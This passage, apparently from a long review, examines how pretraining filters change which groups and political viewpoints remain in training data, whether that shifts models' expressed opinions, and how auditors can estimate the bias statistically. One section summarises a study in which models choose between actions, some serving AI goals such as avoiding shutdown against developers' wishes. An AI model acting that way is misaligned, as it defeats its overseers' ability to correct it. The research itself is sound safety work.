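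| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as reference set | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Most of the filters for offensive language removed women's names at a higher rate than men's. The word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For Perspective, the difference was about four mentions per sample, too few to be meaningful. Both quality classifiers removed men's names at a higher rate. The one trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the Reddit-linked pages used for GPT-3, removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

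The quality classifiers change women's share of mentions more than the word list does because they remove much more text. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions in the unfiltered samples. Based on the table, that share would fall to 21.2% after the word list and rise to 24.7% after the OpenWebText classifier. A developer who used both filters would probably end up with a higher proportion of women's names than the crawl had.

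Stranisci and Hardmeier do not interpret this as a benefit to women, because the quality classifiers do not indicate whether a text is harmful. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences, but 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as offensive. They also found that among Western women whose names the offensive-language filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered pages. The word list was therefore removing text about pornography, where women's names are common, and someone who wanted to exclude that subject might accept the result.

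It is unclear why the quality classifiers removed more of men's text, because the audit did not control for subject. Both classifiers were small copies, each trained on 100,000 documents, so a production filter might behave differently.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, found a similar disagreement between measures in a filter for image datasets. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its picture. The researchers applied it to 12.8 million captioned images and kept the top 30%. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate. Part of the reason must be language, since 48% of all English captions passed. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words.

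The results for women were different in the images. The researchers ran commercial face-recognition software on 100,000 of them and analysed about 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Faces that the software labelled male passed slightly more often than those labelled female. There were 42% more male faces than female faces before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Among people who appeared to be under 20, however, girls and young women were both more numerous and more likely to pass.

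Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, in which groups with less data to begin with lose a larger share of it. The pattern did not hold for every group. When they sorted the faces by apparent race, images grouped as Black had the highest pass rate, although most of the images were in the white group. Software guessed these labels from people's appearance, and such software makes more errors for some groups than for others. CLIP filtering also works differently from a text classifier, so the study is better evidence that a filter can have unplanned social effects than that text filters have these particular effects.

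### Selection bias inside the audits

Auditors choose their samples too, and their choices can bias the results. The school newspapers all used the same website template, and the researchers suspect their sample missed the poorest and richest schools. The AboutMe sites all had an "about" page, and their pages had scored at least 0.5 on an English detector. The comparison excluded sites that scored lower, so the audit probably understates the disadvantage of pages from Asia. Names in Wikidata belong mostly to prominent people, and to far more men than women.

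The problem is most serious in the newest audit. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) again used the August 2024 crawl, this time to audit four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a trained chatbot's inputs and outputs. All four filters look for offensive text: C4's word list, a list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The audit did not include a quality classifier.

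Among 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women, 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans. These rates are many times higher than the 2% to 4% that the same list removed in the 2025 audit, mainly because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

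Comparing only flagged sentences can make a filter appear to affect two groups differently when it does not. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a word list flags 100 sentences about each, or 1%. The other filters flag another 100 sentences about the first group but only 30 about the second. Among flagged sentences, the word list then accounts for 100 out of 200 in the first group (50%) and 100 out of 130 in the second (77%). These percentages differ only because the other filters flag fewer sentences about the second group.

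A real difference in the word list's behaviour would produce the same figures. The 2025 audit provides separate evidence of a real difference for women, since it measured removal over all mentions and still found a higher rate. It did not cover transgender people or Central Americans, so the question remains open for them. The slur list and Dolma's classifier flagged a slightly smaller proportion of transgender mentions than of cisgender ones, which would inflate the word list's share.

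The published rates are also inconsistent. If every sentence in the set has at least one flag, the rates for the four filters must add up to at least 100% in every group, but they add up to only 76.9% for men and 77.3% for cisgender people. Perhaps the researchers used different thresholds to assemble the set than to calculate the rates.

The Central American figure may reflect a few unusual pages. The word list and two of the three guardrails flagged nearly every sentence, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% and the slur list almost none. This uniformity would be easy to explain if most of the sentences came from near-copies of one kind of page, such as an advertisement. The confidence intervals do not account for this possibility because they treat every sentence as independent.

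Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so this figure does not describe flagged text in general. For example, if the systems agreed on 900 of 1,000 flagged sentences, and readers would keep half of those but 95% of the other 100, readers would keep 54.5% overall. A sample with equal numbers of each kind would give 72.5%. Readers do seem likely to find the disputed sentences more acceptable, in which case 88.5% is too high an estimate for flagged text in general.

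The reasons given in the annotations are more useful than the totals. The students kept 76 sentences because they contained practical information. One of these, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, described how a doctor examines a wart. Readers also disagreed about advertisements for sex work. They marked some for removal because the ads treated women as commodities, and marked others to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

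### From authors and mentions to viewpoints

None of the seven audits labelled pages by position on a disputed question. Results about authors offer some indirect evidence, since people in different places and occupations tend to hold different opinions, but the link is weak. Suppose a pool has 500 pages by rural authors, 60% of them in favour of some proposal, and 500 by urban authors, 40% of them in favour, so that overall support is 50%. If a filter keeps 10% of the rural pages and 18% of the urban ones, regardless of opinion within each group, 66 of the 140 surviving pages are in favour, or 47%. In this example, a retention gap as large as the one predicted for the two very different schools lowers support by only three points.

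That calculation holds only if the filter ignores opinion within each group, which none of the audits tested. If rural supporters wrote in a style that the classifier scored badly and rural opponents did not, the shift could be much larger. The filter's treatment of a very small group would hardly change the overall balance of opinion. A thirtyfold cut in African American Language could leave national averages almost unchanged while removing nearly all the text from which a model might learn how opinions differ among its speakers.

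In the school-newspaper study, newspapers in counties that voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2016 had lower average scores (correlation −0.33). In a regression that also included wealth, education and the rural share of the population, a Republican vote share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a score about 1 point lower. Once the regression included vote share, the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant.

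Gururangan and colleagues put this regression in an appendix because the variables are so strongly correlated that the model cannot reliably separate their effects. They thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to explain how students write. The vote also measures the county's politics, not the article's. A student in a Republican county may write a column for either side, or an article that has nothing to do with politics.

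A political tilt could also enter through the reference set. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the web domains in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. The four largest sources were the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, though the *Daily Mail* was also in the top ten. Reddit users' votes decided which links qualified, and in 2016, 43% of those users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. A classifier trained on such a collection would tend to give lower scores to opinions that are rarer there than on the web, if people express them in recognisably different words.

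Screening out falsehood would not explain any such tilt. The researchers scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

In the 2026 audit, the students gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason for keeping 54 of the 500 sentences, and slanted political framing as a reason for removing 17. One sentence they wanted to keep accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. None of the four pretraining filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did, so in this case at least, the political screening came from systems that operate after training. The sentence contained no listed word or slur for the filters to catch,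 and the audit did not test how a quality classifier would have scored the page it came from.

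## Do the removals change the views a model expresses?

To change the views a model expresses, a filter must first shift the balance of opinion in the corpus. Pretraining must then carry that shift into the base model it produces, and the shift must survive post-training. In post-training, developers train the base model further on sample conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, which turns it from a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

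To test whether filtering changes a model's views, researchers would filter one pool in several ways, train an otherwise identical model on each result, and ask the models about disputed questions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on political opinions. The closest is *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which compares 25 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models come from *DataDecide* (2025), a project that trained models on many different corpora and released them all. Two of the corpora, for instance, were filtered with a DCLM quality classifier at cutoffs of 10% and 20%. But the comparison measures only stereotyping. Its two tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version of a sentence than to the alternative, so a model could do well on both and still strongly favor one side on taxation.

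*DataDecide* called for research into "potential biases in data selection methods". Its models are public, so anyone could give them a political questionnaire without repeating the 820,000 GPU hours of pretraining, although small base models answer questionnaires poorly. Until someone does, the evidence comes from studies that test one or two steps of the chain or measure something other than political opinion.

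### Political text in the data and in the models

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the stances in training data with those of the models trained on it. They studied Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose training data do not overlap. They sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each of the four pretraining corpora behind these models, and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They used another model to record whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's stance on that policy is (S − O)/(S + O), which runs from −1 to 1.

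The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They reworded, negated and reversed the statements, combined them with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

The stances expressed in the data and by the model on the eight policies had an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings of model and dataset. Six of the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.96. The seventh, for Pythia and its corpus, the Pile, was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. That interval includes zero, so this pairing does not establish a link.

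The corpora also resembled each other. Only about 5% of pretraining documents had a political leaning, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. The corpora fell on the same side of all eight policies, and the average correlation between their stances was 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's political direction, though it can change the strength of a stance. The two corpora they describe as least curated, the Pile and Falcon's RefinedWeb, differed from Olmo 3's corpora on foreign policy and had a roughly twice as strong stance on free-market economics.

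This is weak evidence for or against an effect of filtering. All four are finished training corpora, and the study has no unfiltered crawl sample to compare them with. If every pipeline removed more of one side's text, the corpora would still resemble each other.

Because the corpora are so similar, a model's stances will also correlate strongly with a corpus it never trained on, which makes the correlation between models and their own corpora weaker evidence of influence. A better test would be whether each model matches its own corpus more closely than it matches the others. The correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a filter that doubled the strength of every stance would leave the 0.88 unchanged. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative and do not claim that altering the data would shift the models in proportion.

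The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 1.66 in Dolmino, the more heavily filtered of Olmo 3's two corpora, and 2.55 in the Pile. Dolmino and the Pile draw on different sources, so the gap may have nothing to do with filters. If they came from one pool, the selection behind the Pile would have to favour left-leaning documents about 1.5 times as strongly as the selection behind Dolmino. On a test set of news articles, the labelling models missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that the true ratios are higher.

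### Training on partisan text

An experiment can show whether political text changes a model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Each corpus contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They then scored each model on the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

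The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift highlighted was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news corpora moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

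The researchers had removed potentially hateful posts from the corpora beforehand, so the shifts came from text that a toxicity filter would mostly keep.

These shifts cannot safely be treated as an upper limit on what filtering could do, even though a quality filter is unlikely to alter a corpus as drastically as these partisan collections did. Both models had already finished their original pretraining, and Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's initial bias is hard to change. A filter acts on all the text from the beginning, before the model has any bias that could limit the filter's effect.

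### Models trained behind a filter

Researchers have trained models on data filtered in different ways, but they measured outcomes other than political opinion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a team at DeepMind filtered C4 with the Perspective toxicity classifier at three thresholds, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filtered version and on the original.

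The filter reduced toxic output, as its designers intended. Human raters judged 11% of the standard model's continuations of tweets in African American Language to be toxic, compared with 2% for the model with the strictest filter. For tweets in the English associated with white Americans, the rate fell from 10% to 4%.

Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text by and about minorities. Loss rose for every group, but it rose more for tweets in African American Language than for other tweets. The standard model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised loss more on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterward.

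Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern without any pretraining filter. They made an already trained GPT-2 less toxic, either by training it further on inoffensive text or by controlling its output. One of the methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned minority identities. They trace the problem to the labelled examples all these methods depend on. Annotators often mistake a dialect they don't know for abuse, and many abusive comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A pretraining filter built from such labels would inherit the same associations.

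Filtering by language changed what image models recognised. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models on 10 billion pairs of images and captions. They trained some models only on pairs with English captions, and others on pairs from the whole world with the captions translated into English. The English-only models identified 43.8% of landmarks in a geographically varied test, compared with 49.5% for the global models. One English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

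The English-only models did better on ImageNet, a standard benchmark made up mostly of Western images, by 70.4% to 68.2%, so a developer who chose the filter by its ImageNet score would have kept it. The researchers trained three copies of each model, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. However, mistaking a tower is a failure of knowledge, which is weak evidence about a model's opinions.

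Loss is also a poor guide to the views a model expresses. Welbl and colleagues warn that a small difference in loss can hide a large bias, and they prove this for filters applied to a model's output. If such a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. For long documents this increase is tiny, even if the filter rejects nearly everything on one side of an issue.

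The same arithmetic applies to pretraining filters. In the earlier example of pages about a proposal, the filter kept 10% of those against and 22% overall, so a model that matched the filtered corpus perfectly would give each opposing page 10/22 of its original probability. This raises the loss on a 500-token opposing page by only ln(2.2)/500 (about 0.0016) per token, even though the share of pages in favour rises from 60% to 82%. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter raised the loss on even the least toxic documents by 0.17, about a hundred times as much. A filter could therefore reverse the balance of opinion on a question without visibly changing the loss.

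### Removing text about AI, and adding it

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) covers almost every step from filtering the data to the views a model expresses, though its subject is AI and its filter is a list of keywords. It tests whether a model learns how to behave partly from what people write about AI systems. If the web is full of stories about machines that deceive their makers, a model that is told it is an AI might predict that it should do the same.

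The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's filtered corpus, then on 50 billion tokens of more selective data. One model saw this text unchanged. For another, a blocklist removed documents that discussed AI or that portrayed intelligent machines and similar characters negatively. It flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating some of the remaining documents. The other two models saw all the original text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

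The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action served a goal that an AI might have against its developers' wishes, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers derived 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and similar material, and generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each scenario. They used the other 1,503 scenarios, which came from textbooks and had no matching documents, to test whether the effect extended to unfamiliar situations.

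The table shows the percentage of answers that chose the misaligned action. The last two columns use the article scenarios. In the final column, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training | After post-training, with assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
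| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

In the base models, removing text about AI lowered the rate on the article scenarios by 14 percentage points, while adding good examples lowered it by 36. Doing both brought it to 4%, only slightly lower than adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers may gain more by adding good examples than by trying to remove every bad one.

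The comparison gives adding documents an advantage over removing them, because the researchers wrote the new documents for the kind of situation the test covers. They also tried stories about virtuous AI companions in more ordinary settings, which worked much less well. The blocklist was less precise, since it removed favourable discussion along with unfavourable.

The filtering may also have left the model with a vaguer idea of AI and no particular opinion about it. On a separate personality questionnaire, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on undesirable traits such as narcissism. The researchers attribute the higher scores to answers closer to random guesses, because the filtered model knew little about how an AI system should behave.

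When the amount of training is fixed, a quality filter that drops more of one side's pages also gives the model more of the other side's. Adding examples had a large effect, so such a filter could plausibly shift opinions, but *Alignment Pretraining* did not test one. It also had only one run for each condition because of the cost of pretraining. Its error bars reflect variation between prompts rather than between training runs, and the smaller differences, such as the rise from 45% to 51%, could be partly due to chance.

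### What survives post-training

Post-training reduced the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models on the article scenarios from 14 points to 4. However, the gap was 10 points (41% against 31%) when the prompt began with a sentence telling the model it was an AI assistant. More of the benefit of good examples remained after post-training, at 22 points without that sentence and 29 with it.

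The model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the unfiltered model, at 27% against 35%. When the researchers instead added bad examples only in a final billion tokens of training, the rate was 74% in the base model and still 46% after post-training.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, had found a similar reversal with toxic text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up as much as 25% of the total. They then scored the toxicity of the models' output on two sets of prompts, using a scale from 0 to 100.

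On ToxiGen, where a higher score means more toxic output, the base model trained on C4 alone scored 41.4, and the one trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the C4 model scored 38.9 and the 4chan model scored 27.5, so the model that had seen more abuse now produced less of it. Training on sample conversations alone produced a much smaller difference (39.3 and 37.6). The benefit weakened once the share of 4chan text went much above 10%.

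Li and colleagues' explanation is that when a concept such as toxicity is rare in the training text, the model's internal representation of it overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so later training can't suppress it cleanly. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations detected toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 4chan data. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, which is least reliable for models that have had strict filtering. Welbl and colleagues found that human raters disagreed with most of the high scores Perspective gave to such models' outputs, and that 30% of the high-scoring outputs from their most strictly filtered model contained the word "gay".

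These reversals show that an effect measured on a base model can run in the opposite direction in the finished assistant. They probably depend on post-training that pushes against the behaviour in question, as safety training does with toxicity. If developers do nothing about a model's opinion on, say, farm subsidies, there is less reason to expect a reversal, and a shift from pretraining might remain.

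Developers may also unintentionally reinforce a political leaning. In Olmo 3's post-training data, Ceron and colleagues found 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one among the sample conversations, and 4.5 among the preference pairs. The highest ratio in the pretraining corpora was 2.55. The sample conversations also had significantly stronger stances on five of the eight policies.

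The researchers note that the model's stances already correlated with its data at 0.91 or 0.92 before post-training, and infer that pretraining had established the link. This inference is reasonable for the base model, but the finished assistant's stances could come from either stage because the post-training data lean the same way as the pretraining data.

Enough late training can also restore what a filter removed. When Pouget and colleagues switched an English-only model to global data for the last sixth of its training, its landmark accuracy reached 46.2%. Switching for the last third brought it to 49.2%, nearly the same as a model trained on global data throughout. Post-training usually makes up far less than a sixth of a language model's training.

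### How opinion tests can mislead

A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. When Feng and colleagues gave GPT-2 the statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, it wrote about women entrepreneurs and whether they would hire a white man. A second program then classified whether the response agreed with the statement. This program matched human judgement on 97% of the responses that took a clear position, but many responses from small models take no clear position. Ceron and colleagues likewise attributed Pythia's weak correlation to invalid answers.

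The order of the options can matter as much as their content. Tice and colleagues presented every scenario in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position preference of their base models, which would pull its score towards 50% and make the filter look more effective than it was. For most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, position would decide about a fifth of the answers. If the unfiltered model scored 31% on the rest, the same as the filtered model's overall score, its total would be 35%, so position could account for about 4 of the 14 points separating the two models.

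Wording causes a similar problem. A model that agrees with whatever it reads will seem to have firm opinions if every statement points the same way, so Ceron and colleagues included negated and reversed versions. Even so, a near-zero score on their stance measure may come from a model that has learned both sides of a debate equally, or from one that has learned nothing about it.

Recording only a model's most likely answer can hide or exaggerate a filter's effect. Suppose a filter raises the probability that a model supports a proposal from 60% to 82%. The most likely answer is "in favour" both times, so the change would not show up. A drop from 51% to 49%, however, would look like a complete reversal. Sampling many answers avoids both errors, but the result still depends on the prompt, as in the earlier example of articles and comment threads.

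Feng and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the political compass has vague statements and unclear scoring, tilts results towards libertarianism and concentrates on Western debates. It also reduces 62 answers to two numbers, so opposite shifts on different issues might cancel out. For example, a quality classifier could favour the left on housing and the right on energy, because wording differs between debates.

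A model's political leaning can also affect tasks that do not ask for an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained their partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false news, using the same labelled examples for each. The version trained on left-leaning news correctly classified 89.9% of the test posts about Black people, compared with 88.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. For posts about white people, the right-leaning version did better, at 86.9% compared with 86.2%. When detecting false news, models were generally stricter on the other side's outlets than on their own. The differences were small, but they affected which posts and articles a moderation system would remove, and a questionnaire would not have revealed them.

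## Can the bias be detected from the data?

An auditor can look for a shift of opinion in a corpus without training a model, but needs some information about the pages that the filter discarded. The standard statistical checks use only the recorded information about those pages and can miss a large bias. Reading even a modest random sample of the discarded pages reveals far more.

### Little's test

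The best-known check is a test for data missing completely at random (MCAR), which the statistician Roderick Little published in 1988. As Li (2013) explains in *Little's Test of Missing Completely at Random*, it groups records by which of their values are missing, then compares each group's averages with those expected if every group came from the same population. For a group j with n_j records, observed averages ȳ_j, expected averages μ̂_j and covariance matrix Σ̂_j, the statistic is

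d² = Σ n_j (ȳ_j − μ̂_j)ᵀ Σ̂_j⁻¹ (ȳ_j − μ̂_j),

where the sum runs over the groups. If the data are MCAR, d² approximately follows a chi-square distribution, so a very large value is evidence against MCAR.

An auditor might know the length of every page in a pool but the viewpoint of only the kept ones. In that case, d² measures only the difference in average length between kept and discarded pages. If 220 kept pages average 700 words, 780 discarded pages average 600, and the standard deviation is 500, d² is 6.9. If pages were discarded at random, d² would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects MCAR. But quality classifiers are already known to discard pages nonrandomly, and the result concerns length rather than opinion. A blocklist of web addresses could produce the same rejection, even though its removals are missing at random (MAR).

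A badly biased filter can also pass the test, such as the one in the earlier example that raised support for a proposal from 60% to 82%. If length were unrelated to both viewpoint and selection, the kept and discarded pages would have about the same average length, and d² would be unremarkable. Li notes that a rejection is enough to rule out MCAR, but that the test can fail to reject data that violate it. The test is unsuitable for categorical variables, such as the type of site, and it ignores records in which every value is missing.

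An extension of the test checks whether the gaps could depend only on properties recorded for everyone. Li demonstrates it on fictional blood-test data for 371 people, of whom only 122 have all four measurements. The basic test rejects MCAR (p = 0.028). The extended test, which adjusts for weight, age and sex, finds no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.32), and Li concludes that the gaps can reasonably be attributed to those three properties. This is plausible but not proven, because the test uses none of the missing measurements.

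### Why no test can separate MAR from MNAR

Data are missing not at random (MNAR), rather than missing at random (MAR), if discarded pages differ in viewpoint from kept pages with the same record. An auditor cannot determine this from the observed data alone. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model an analyst fits, some MAR model fits the observed data equally well.

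Their proof splits any model of incomplete data into three parts: how often each pattern of missing values occurs, how the observed values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed ones. The data provide information only about the first two. An analyst can therefore fit an MNAR model, keep those two parts, and replace the third with one that satisfies MAR. The new model predicts exactly the same observed data.

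The table shows how this works using the 1,000 pages from the earlier example, divided between news sites and forums. For each type of site, the auditor can see the counts of kept pages and the total discarded. Each of the last two columns gives a possible explanation of what the discarded pages contained, with pages in favour listed before pages against.

| Type of site | Kept (for / against) | Discarded | Discarded if MNAR (for / against) | Discarded if MAR (for / against) |
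|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90 / 10 | 300 | 210 / 90 | 270 / 30 |
| Forums | 90 / 30 | 480 | 210 / 270 | 360 / 120 |

Under the MNAR explanation, the filter kept 30% of supporting pages and 10% of opposing pages on both types of site. The 90 supporting news pages that survived must then have come from 300, so the filter discarded 210.

Under the MAR explanation, the filter kept a quarter of news pages and a fifth of forum pages, regardless of viewpoint. The discarded pages from each type of site then have the same mix of viewpoints as the kept ones. Nine in ten of the kept news pages are in favour, so 270 of the 300 discarded news pages would be too.

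Both explanations reproduce every count the auditor can see, but one implies that 60% of the pool was in favour and the other implies 81%. Neither more pages of the same kind nor a better statistical test would help the auditor choose between them.

Researchers sometimes test MAR against MNAR, for instance by treating the estimated error correlation in a Heckman selection model as a sign of selection. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such tests are valid only if the assumed family of models is right, which the data cannot fully confirm.

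### How wide is the range of possible answers?

Without any assumption about the discarded pages, the data still limit the answer to a range. Charles Manski, an economist, set out this approach in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989) and gave a general version in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). The lowest possible share comes from assuming that no discarded page holds the view, and the highest from assuming that all of them do:

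P(view | kept) P(kept) ≤ P(view) ≤ P(view | kept) P(kept) + P(discarded).

The standard filters described earlier kept 2.1% of a sample of Common Crawl. If 80% of the kept pages on some question hold a view, the lower limit on the share that held it before filtering is 0.8 × 0.021, or 1.7%. Adding the 97.9% that the filters discarded gives an upper limit of 99.6%.

Much of that 97.9% was in other languages or was not readable prose, so an auditor might consider only the 13% of the text that passed the rule-based filters. The later steps kept about 16% of that text. The view's share of it could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 97%, so the auditor still cannot tell whether the view is rare or nearly universal.

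Opinion pollsters have the same problem when few people respond. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), Dominitz and Manski examined a *New York Times* and Siena College poll taken before the 2024 US presidential election. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses, a rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, which accounts only for chance. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points, and even an unlimited number of respondents would not reduce that error.

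Dominitz and Manski also show that knowing people's background does not narrow the range by itself. The same is true in the table of news sites and forums, where support could be anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5% on news sites and from 15% to 95% on forums. Weighting these limits by the number of pages gives 18% to 96% overall, the same range as without any information about the type of site.

### Sampling the discarded pages

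Anyone who can read the discarded pages can narrow this range from 98 points to about 6 by checking a random sample of 1,000 of those on the question. The share of the sample expressing the view has a margin of error of at most about 3 points. If that share is 55%, the estimate for the whole pool is 0.021 × 80% + 0.979 × 55%, or 55.5%, with a likely range of about 52% to 59%.

Survey statisticians have used this approach since 1946, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed mailing a cheap questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then paying for interviews with a subsample of those who had not replied. In *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018) study modern versions for the US Economic Census and explain that a probability sample, in which chance determines who is selected, gives a cross-section of the nonrespondents. Staff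 who choose for themselves may pursue the people who seem easiest to persuade, and those people tend to resemble the ones who have already replied. Similarly, an auditor who read only the discarded pages that scored just below the cutoff would tend to see pages that resemble the ones the filter kept.

Some of the nonrespondents in a follow-up survey still do not answer, so Thompson and colleagues have to assume that these people's answers are missing at random. A follow-up sample of filtered-out web pages does not need this assumption, because it has no nonresponse.

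Finding pages on the right subject is harder. About 5% of the pretraining documents that Ceron and colleagues labelled had a political leaning. If discarded pages are similar, 1,000 chosen at random would include about 50 with a leaning, and an estimate based on those 50 would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Few if any would discuss a particular proposal. An auditor could first use keywords or a topic classifier to find relevant pages, but this search is also a filter, and it would bias the result if it matched one side's vocabulary more often than the other's.

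For some corpora, the discarded pages are already public. Anyone can download FineWeb and read the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rejected. ClassiCC-PT, a Portuguese corpus of 120 billion tokens, includes a score for how educational or scientific each document is. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) kept only the documents that scored above 2.5, about 10 billion tokens, and an outsider could sample the other 110 billion without running a classifier. Both larger corpora had already been filtered, so a sample would show only the effect of the last step.

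### Using the classifier's scores

An auditor can use a sample of discarded pages to measure how far filtering has shifted the mix of opinion in the data, but needs the classifier, or at least its scores, to explain the shift.

An auditor could run the classifier on texts whose viewpoint is known. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote pages in a different style while trying to preserve their information. An auditor could instead change a page's stance, altering as little else as possible, and score both versions. A consistent difference would show that the classifier reacts to the words people use to express a position. Even if there were no difference, the filter could still shift the balance of opinion in the data, because supporters and opponents may write in different formats. Scoring ordinary pages written by both sides would detect either effect but not separate them.

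Rescoring assumes that the auditor has the classifier the developers used. Lucy and colleagues had to rebuild filters from published descriptions, and they note that some descriptions are too vague for an exact copy. Developers may also use unreleased classifiers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tested the public DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on three sets of quality judgments, and two in-house classifiers did better on all three. An audit that used the public classifiers would reveal little about a corpus filtered with either in-house classifier.

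An auditor can get a fuller picture by comparing viewpoints across the whole range of scores. The auditor divides the pool into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and weights the results by the size of the bands. Sampling by band matters because, at a retention rate of 2.1%, a simple random sample of 1,000 pages would contain only about 21 that the filter kept. The auditor can then use one set of labels to estimate the effect of many cutoffs, which is useful because developers apply the same kind of score differently. Lucy and colleagues report that RedPajama used a cutoff of 0.25 with a classifier based on pages cited by Wikipedia, while GPT-3 and the Pile sampled pages according to their scores.

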